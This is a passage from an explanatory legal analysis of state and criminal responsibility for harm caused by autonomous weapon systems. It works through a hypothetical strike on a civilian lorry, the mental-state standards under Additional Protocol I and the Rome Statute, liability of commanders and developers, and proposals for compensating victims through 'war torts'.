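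Bo and colleagues suggest that engineers list possible failures during development and sort them into categories such as "accident" and "error". The list would help investigators and make it harder for a state to call a failure unforeseen when its own engineers had listed it. Some governments may not want such a list for that reason.

Some experts judge care by the "reasonable commander" standard. They ask whether a reasonable person in the same position, knowing only what the commander could reasonably have found out by then, would have acted the same way. A reasonable commander might rely more on sensor data to verify a military base than to verify a bridge.

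The standard works less well when the people involved know different things. A commander may reasonably trust a manual that says the munition ignores lorries, while the state's own test engineers know that it does not. The attack was careful given what the commander knew, but it looks careless when the engineers' knowledge is included. Scholars still debate the standard, and whether the attack counts as careless depends partly on whose conduct a court or another government considers.

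### Attributing the conduct to a state

States act through people, so the conduct of soldiers and officials acting in their official capacity counts as the state's own, even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. With an AWS, the relevant people may include those who specified, tested and reviewed the weapon, those who set its target profile, and the commander who launched it.

Lawyers disagree about whether a single person, such as the commander, must be responsible for the decision to use an autonomous weapon and all the legal judgements that go with it, or whether the whole chain of command and control shares that responsibility. This disagreement matters less for state responsibility than for criminal trials, because a state cannot avoid responsibility by showing that the fault lay with its testers instead of its commander. Investigators must still find a duty that somebody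 failed to perform, which is difficult when everyone relied on an earlier decision by someone else.

Participants in SIPRI's 2022 workshop said that states have a "meta-responsibility" to organise a proper chain of command and control. A claimant could then point to a badly organised chain without having to identify the person who failed. But states have not explained what a proper chain looks like for an autonomous weapon system.

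**Private developers.** A software company's conduct does not normally count as the state's. Bo and colleagues describe three ways in which the state may still be responsible:

- The company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or the state later adopted the conduct as its own. An example is a company that, as part of a state project, develops an AWS that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.
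- The state did not review the company's weapon adequately, or did not review it at all.
- The state did not exercise due diligence to prevent violations by private actors. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for their rules, which could arguably include regulating developers.

A state that skips a review or fails to regulate answers for its own omission, not for the company's code.

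A state that supplies an AWS may also be responsible for what the recipient does with it. Under Article 16 of the Commission's articles, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another to commit a wrongful act. Some lawyers think the supplier must have intended to facilitate the violation, while others think it is enough that the weapons contributed materially to it. A broad reading of the duty to ensure respect would also oblige suppliers to try to prevent violations by other states. How much they must do would depend on the gravity of the breach, their means and their influence over the recipient. States dispute this reading. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty have firmer duties. They must refuse a transfer if they know the weapons will be used for war crimes, and must otherwise assess the risk of serious violations.

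### The lorry strike in three versions

The following versions of the strike are hypothetical and do not come from the SIPRI reports. In each, soldiers launched the munition, so the attack is attributable to their state. The remaining dispute is over whether the state breached an obligation.

In one version, the state has reviewed the munition, tested it thoroughly, trained the crew and checked the plain for traffic shortly before launch. A sensor fails because of a fault that testing had not revealed, and the munition misidentifies the lorry as a tank. This meets both conditions for a lawful accident, so there is probably no violation, although the state may choose to compensate the driver's family. Switzerland's position might encourage the driver's government to bring a claim, but that government would still have to identify the rule the state broke. Once the state knows about the fault,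 it cannot call another such strike unforeseen.

Suppose that the sensor works but the state never reviewed the munition, whose target profile also fits some lorries. If the state is a party to Additional Protocol I, it had already breached its duty of review when the strike took place, but that breach does not by itself make the strike unlawful. To obtain reparation for the lorry driver's death on this basis, the claimant would have to show that a proper review would have prevented it, perhaps by restricting where the munition could be used. A more direct argument is that a state which never found out what its weapon would hit did not take all feasible precautions. This argument also works against a state that is not a party to the Protocol.

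In the remaining version, a contractor supplies a faulty software update, and the munition starts to confuse lorries with tanks. The state cannot simply blame the contractor, because its own forces carried out the attack. It would have to show that it tested the update with due care. There is some agreement that a modification requires a new legal review if it changes the weapon's behaviour in a way that affects compliance with IHL, as this one clearly does. If no reasonable test would have found the fault, the case resembles the sensor failure. If the contractor worked under the state's direction or control, its conduct may also count as the state's. The programmers' personal criminal liability is a separate question.

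### Preparing for an investigation before an incident

Bo and colleagues mostly recommend steps that states would have to take before an incident. They say states should specify who must do what, when and where in developing and using an AWS, and identify technical features that would make conduct too hard to trace. States should also exchange information about how they review weapons, advise and train their forces, and investigate incidents. This exchange looks the most achievable, since a government can describe its procedures without revealing its findings on a particular weapon. It could also lead to "decision logs" recording who decided what, when and where.

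Clear roles would help in the case of the commander who trusted a misleading manual. Bo and colleagues call for a model of "responsible reliance", which would set out how people can safely rely on assessments that others made earlier. Boulanin and Bo add that if roles were clearly divided, users would know what the law expects of them and it would be easier to detect who had failed to comply.

Much of this depends on how militaries buy their weapons. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) examines how states are speeding up purchases of AI for military operations, including AI in weapons. In January 2026, for example, the US Secretary of War directed his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. With software, the stages of specifying, buying and testing often overlap and repeat. States also carry out legal reviews during procurement,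 as SIPRI (2026) noted in announcing a Geneva event on the report, so faster buying could leave less time for them.

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states adapt their procurement to their legal obligations, publish what they expect of suppliers and discuss procurement internationally. States also need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims. In the version with the faulty update, that capacity could decide whether the state took due care. A contract can specify what the supplier must prove and who is accountable for certain failures. It may make the contractor pay, but it cannot release the state from its obligations to other states.

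They also want the published expectations to cover acceptable error rates and testing protocols. These would be useful only if they specified the environment they apply to. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how states apply their commitments on responsible military AI when buying it.

The GGE has discussed investigations only briefly. Bo and colleagues quote 2021 language under which states must provide for investigations of "reasonable suspicions of violations". The draft before the group in March 2026 had a separate part on accountability, Box V. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), the campaign's statement to the group, shows that the first two paragraphs of that part take up the 2019 guiding principles on machines and on the chain of command.

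Other draft provisions would help an investigator more. According to a UN transcript, one delegation considered it particularly important to keep the provisions on traceability and on legal reviews, including reviews after a system is substantively modified. According to another UN transcript, Mexico welcomed the addition of predictability, explainability and traceability as a basis for accountability. To make traceability work, states would also have to agree on what an AWS must record, how long they must keep the records and who outside the state may see them.

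## Holding commanders, operators and developers criminally responsible

The driver's government can win a claim against the state without showing which soldier or official was at fault. A prosecutor has a harder task, because a criminal court convicts a particular person. The prosecutor must prove conduct that a war crimes provision covers (the material element) and the state of mind that the provision requires (the mental element). The prosecutor must also prove that the accused took part in a way the law punishes, for example by committing the crime, assisting it or failing to restrain subordinates who committed it.

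No one had been prosecuted for war crimes over an AWS, or any other AI-enabled targeting system, by the time Marta Bo, lead author of SIPRI's 2022 report, reviewed the subject in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). Lawyers therefore have to work from treaty texts, scholarship and cases about other weapons.

### What the accused must have done

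Additional Protocol I, which leaves prosecution to national courts, and the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), define the crime of attacking civilians differently. Under Additional Protocol I, an unlawful attack is a war crime only if it causes death or injury. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, whatever the result. If the munition had dived at the lorry and missed, only the Rome Statute could apply. National laws follow one definition or the other, so the outcome may depend on where the trial takes place.

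Bo and colleagues think that having to prove a result is a particular problem with an AWS, because opaque software makes it hard to link the attack to the deaths. In the lorry case, the wreckage would probably show what killed the driver, but it would be harder to show that the accused's decision, rather than a bad update or enemy jamming, sent the munition to the lorry.

Neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute has a separate crime of failing to distinguish between civilians and military objectives, though that charge would seem to fit a case where nobody aimed at the driver. The Protocol does criminalise launching an "indiscriminate attack", but only if the attacker knows it will cause excessive civilian harm, so this is really a crime of disproportionate attack. The Rome Statute's version is narrower still, because the harm must be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall"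 military advantage.

International courts and scholars have partly filled the gap with tests borrowed from IHL. They also treat an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker fails to take the necessary precautions. Judges applying these tests would have to decide what counts as a "specific" military objective, which is disputed, and how reliable a weapon must be. Although diplomats can leave such questions open, a defendant is entitled to know in advance what the law forbids.

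Failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, so a prosecutor could use a commander's failure to check the plain for traffic only as evidence of something else, such as an intention to hit civilians. The court would still have to decide whether checking a target with an AWS means verifying an actual target, a type of target or everything in the area that could trigger the weapon.

The law is also unsettled if an operator sees the munition turn towards the lorry, could abort the attack and does nothing. Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so, and some national laws punish such failures. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law also makes them criminal. The states that drafted the Rome Statute left out a general provision on omissions because they could not agree on its requirements. Bo expects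 these cases to become more important, because people will increasingly supervise attacks that machines carry out. She also cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, who questions whether a strike caused by a system failure counts as the user's act at all.

### What the accused must have known or intended

Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind:

- **Direct intent:** the person wants to do the forbidden thing, as when a user programs an AWS to attack civilians.
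- **Indirect intent:** the person has another aim but is practically certain that the forbidden result will follow.
- **Recklessness:** the person foresees an unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway.
- ***Dolus eventualis*:** the person foresees the risk and accepts the result or is indifferent to it. This concept comes from civil law systems, such as those of most European countries, and lawyers disagree about how far it differs from recklessness.
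- **Negligence:** the person does not foresee a risk that a reasonably careful person would have foreseen.

Under Additional Protocol I, the accused must have acted "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary says this covers recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and international tribunals have taken the same view, though some lawyers dispute it. The Rome Statute generally requires "intent and knowledge", which means the accused must mean to cause a consequence or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Many scholars conclude that this excludes recklessness, since a reckless person knows only that something may happen. It is less clear whether the ICC could accept *dolus eventualis*, because the provisions on unlawful attacks use the word "intentionally", and lawyers disagree about whether it means the same as the general rule.

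According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), a commander or programmer may contribute causally to an attack, but legal responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness.

A prosecutor can rarely prove intent or knowledge directly, so documents are important evidence. If a legal review approves a munition only for open country, for example, the manual should include that limit. Bo and colleagues note that ignoring the limit could help prove either. But a user who follows the manual may normally rely on it.

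### The lorry strike and what the commander knew

Suppose the commander knows that the munitions mistake 5% of lorries for tanks, and launches enough to attack every vehicle they flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of hitting at least one lorry is 5% when one lorry is present, 64% with 20 and 99% with 90. At the junction, with 380 lorries, the chance that none is hit is about three in a billion. More traffic can therefore change the commander's state of mind from awareness of a risk to virtual certainty, even if the weapon and the wish to destroy tanks stay the same.

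The following table shows the likely results under the two treaties if the driver dies. The case is hypothetical and does not come from the SIPRI report.

| What the commander knew | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was virtually certain to hit civilians | Probably a war crime | Possibly a war crime |
| There was a real risk, which the commander accepted | Possibly a war crime | Probably not |
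| Nothing of the risk, but should have known | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |
| Nothing, because nobody could have foreseen the fault | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |

Bo and colleagues consider indirect intent, where a person is virtually certain of the result, sufficient under both treaties. In her later article, however, Bo cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that these crimes require direct intent, so an ICC prosecutor could not assume that indirect intent would be enough.

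The defence could also argue that the commander was attacking tanks and that the lorries were incidental harm, which IHL permits if it is not excessive. The prosecutor would reply that the munitions select the lorries and dive on them, so the lorries are not hit as a by-product of hitting tanks. The prosecutor's argument seems better. If the judges rejected it, they would have to decide whether destroying 19 lorries to destroy 19 tanks was "clearly excessive", and a conviction would be far from certain.

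If the commander knows that a few lorries cross the plain each day and attacks anyway, the prosecutor could argue under Additional Protocol I that this was reckless and therefore wilful. The prosecutor would do better to charge the commander with making civilians the object of attack, because the crime of indiscriminate attack also requires knowledge that excessive harm will follow. The risk must also be unjustifiable, and a 5% chance of hitting one lorry might be justifiable if the attack would destroy 20 tanks. Under the Rome Statute, it is hard to show that harm with such a low chance "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

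If the manual warned about lorries and the commander never read it, the commander should have known about the risk. This is negligence, which neither treaty treats as sufficient for these crimes. National law may be stricter. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) names Azerbaijan and the Netherlands as countries where people can commit war crimes through negligence. US military law also punishes some negligent killings. Soldiers normally have immunity for acts of violence in war, but only if the acts comply with IHL.

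In 1921 a court in Leipzig set a precedent of sorts when it convicted a German captain of causing death through culpable negligence, after he passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. Crootof points out that a court today would probably find that he acted intentionally, so the case does little to support punishing honest mistakes. Negligence would also be hard to prove with an AWS. People tend to trust automated systems too much, and a poorly designed interface can hide signs of trouble, so a careful commander might have made the same mistake.

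Both treaties exclude the version in which the fault was unforeseeable, because nobody can intend or know of something they could not foresee. The dispute would be about whether testing should have revealed the fault. However, a commander could not escape liability just by choosing a weapon that nobody understands, because knowing that the munition is unpredictable means knowing about a risk, even without knowing how it will fail.

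### Commanders and their subordinates

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible for it. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that covers failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if forces under their effective control commit crimes and the commander "knew or … should have known" about them but did not take all necessary and reasonable measures in response.

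The "should have known" standard appeals to lawyers who worry about autonomous weapons because it includes some forms of negligence. It applies as usual when a human subordinate misuses an AWS. If an operator deliberately sets the munition to target lorries and the commander ignores reports of it, both can be guilty.

Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed an offence, so it is difficult to apply when no human subordinate has done so. Some scholars compare an AWS to a soldier under command. The usual objection is that a machine has no intent and cannot be punished. The Rome Statute applies only to natural persons, and the GGE's guiding principles state that these weapons should not be treated as if they were human. Crootof adds that commanders may lack effective control over a weapon that reacts faster than they can intervene.

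It is also unclear what would put a commander on notice. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". One earlier misidentification by a munition might meet that standard for that munition alone, or for every munition running the same software. Some scholars would call a commander negligent for not installing an available update known to make the weapon more accurate.

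Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that courts overcome the objection by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that developers, procurement officers and operators could count as commanders too. They also propose treating AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators", which would make people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on the systems in ways that make unlawful results more likely. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that recommended targets in Gaza for humans to approve.

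The proposal is inventive, but it would be hard for judges to adopt because the Rome Statute requires them to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. Crootof had already objected that earlier proposals of this kind amount to punishing negligence. She argues that negligence is so common in war that nearly every commander would become a war criminal, and that prosecutions would then look political or not happen at all. This may be too pessimistic about a standard limited to gross negligence, which she herself says tribunals already apply to commanders whose human subordinates commit crimes.

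Criminal responsibility for the use of AWS remains an unsettled subject. Gerald Mako's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (Lieber Institute, 2026), for example, argues that command responsibility fails when applied to AWS because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later recommends the doctrine as a key way of holding commanders to account for weapons with foreseeable and serious defects. A commander who knowingly uses a defective weapon may be directly liable, at least where recklessness is enough, and the prosecutor would not need to prove that a subordinate committed a crime.

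### Developers as accomplices

Engineers make many of the decisions that determine what an AWS will attack. Criminal responsibility is easy to establish for a programmer who deliberately makes an AWS attack civilians, even if the commander who launches it suspects nothing, because the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through an innocent person. For other developers, Bo and colleagues consider aiding and abetting the most suitable charge, since an accomplice can act far from the crime and long before it. A prosecutor would still face several obstacles.

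A war crime must have a sufficient connection to an armed conflict. A developer who wrote the recognition software five years before the war may have had no such connection, whereas one who updated it during the fighting might. The developer's work must also have had a substantial effect on the crime, and lawyers disagree about how large an effect that requires. The effect can be hard to prove because several teams may have written different parts of the software, perhaps for other purposes, and the commander may have changed the settings afterwards. It is much easier to connect a developer to the crime if they work with the unit and help to set the target profile for an attack.

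The prosecutor must then prove that the developer knew about the conflict and knew that the work would assist a war crime. At the ICC, the developer must also have acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Suppose an engineer learns that the army is using the munition against civilian traffic and continues improving it to keep the job. The engineer knows that the work assists a crime but arguably does not act for the purpose of facilitating it. Commentators disagree about how much the purpose requirement adds, but it makes developers difficult to prosecute at the ICC.

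Liability for assisting a crime also requires that someone committed one. If the commander reasonably trusted the software and the engineers honestly thought it worked, there may have been no crime. Prosecutors might then look at the officials who approved the weapon. Gaeta, whom Bo cites, suggests that a serious failure to carry out a legal review could make the reviewers criminally responsible. This depends on reading the duty of legal review as binding individuals as well as states, which is far from settled.

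### The dispute over an accountability gap

Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that AWS create an accountability gap because neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for people involved in using fully autonomous weapons. Without such accountability, victims do not see anyone punished and commanders have less reason to be careful. Crootof defines the gap more narrowly. She thinks existing criminal law can deal with people who use an AWS recklessly or to commit a crime. In her "hard case", an AWS does something that looks like a war crime although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She concludes that nobody can or should be convicted in such a case.

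The American military lawyer Dunlap, in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, replied to Human Rights Watch that nobody can "guarantee" accountability for any weapon and that existing legal tools are sufficient. Other defenders of existing law say that commanders are always accountable for the weapons their forces use. This is true of military accountability, which includes losing a command or facing discipline, but it does not show that a criminal court could convict a commander who had no guilty state of mind.

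Heller (2023) makes a stronger argument by comparing AWS with human soldiers. A soldier who destroys a lorry after mistaking it for a tank is not a war criminal, and neither is one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. On this view, AWS are a problem only if they widen the gap in criminal responsibility, and Heller expects them to misidentify targets less often than people do.

Bo replies that nobody has the statistics on human targeting errors needed for this comparison. She also doubts that human and machine errors can be counted separately. An analyst may choose poor training data, the software may then recommend the wrong target, and an officer may approve it in seconds. Each person involved can blame someone else. Bo accepts that the gap existed before AWS, but does not think the law should treat it as inevitable.

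Heller seems right that wrongful deaths for which nobody is guilty are nothing new. But even with a lower error rate, if each person relies on an earlier check, a state can organise an attack so that nobody knows enough to be guilty, even though the state as a whole has all the information.

There is also a danger that a court under pressure to convict someone will choose the operator closest to the weapon, who may have had little control over it. Bo cites research on aviation accidents which found that people continued to blame pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

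In *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, Kuwali supports a "chain of responsibility" that would divide liability among designers, programmers, commanders and the state. This could help a court identify who neglected a duty. It would not establish the intent or knowledge required for a war crime, so for honest mistakes it suits compensation claims better than criminal trials.

### Paying for harm without proving a crime

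Crootof proposes to fill the gap with "war torts", modelled on the domestic law that makes people pay for injuries they cause. Her 2016 article would make states strictly liable for harm caused by their AWS, so victims would not have to prove that anyone was careless. She argues that it would be nearly impossible to trace an accident to one person's carelessness, and that the state controls how its forces design and use the weapons and can afford to pay. She adds that strict liability gives the state a reason to use the weapons less often, whereas a negligence rule would let it use them as much as it liked if it took reasonable care each time.

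Her main example is Iran Air Flight 655. In July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, running in a semi-autonomous mode, had labelled the aircraft a fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting it was not a threat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone on the ship.

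Crootof infers that states may be more willing to pay than to accept moral blame. The United States had offered compensation soon after the attack, and many states make voluntary payments to civilians they harm. But a state that pays voluntarily chooses when to pay and how much, and it would lose that freedom under a binding rule.

The 2016 proposal is also weak because it defines war torts as serious violations of IHL, and a strike caused by an unforeseeable fault may not violate IHL at all. The definition could therefore exclude the families that strict liability is meant to help. *War Torts* (Crootof 2022), a later article with the same main title, avoids this by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts, with any weapon. Covering every weapon also removes a bad incentive, since states that had to pay only for harm caused by AWS could save money by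 using less accurate weapons.

The wider scheme would cost states much more, so it would be harder to get them to agree. Victims who sue now often face state immunity, and the evidence they need may be classified, as the Lieber Institute article notes. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved consent. In 2016 Crootof therefore suggested a special tribunal, with independent officials who could bring claims on victims' behalf.

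She acknowledges that states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. She expects autonomous weapons to be different because a disaster would lead to demands for punishment, and states would rather pay compensation than see courts stretch criminal law to meet those demands. That is possible, but a government that expects to settle such cases one at a time, as the United States did with Iran, has little reason to accept a general duty to pay.
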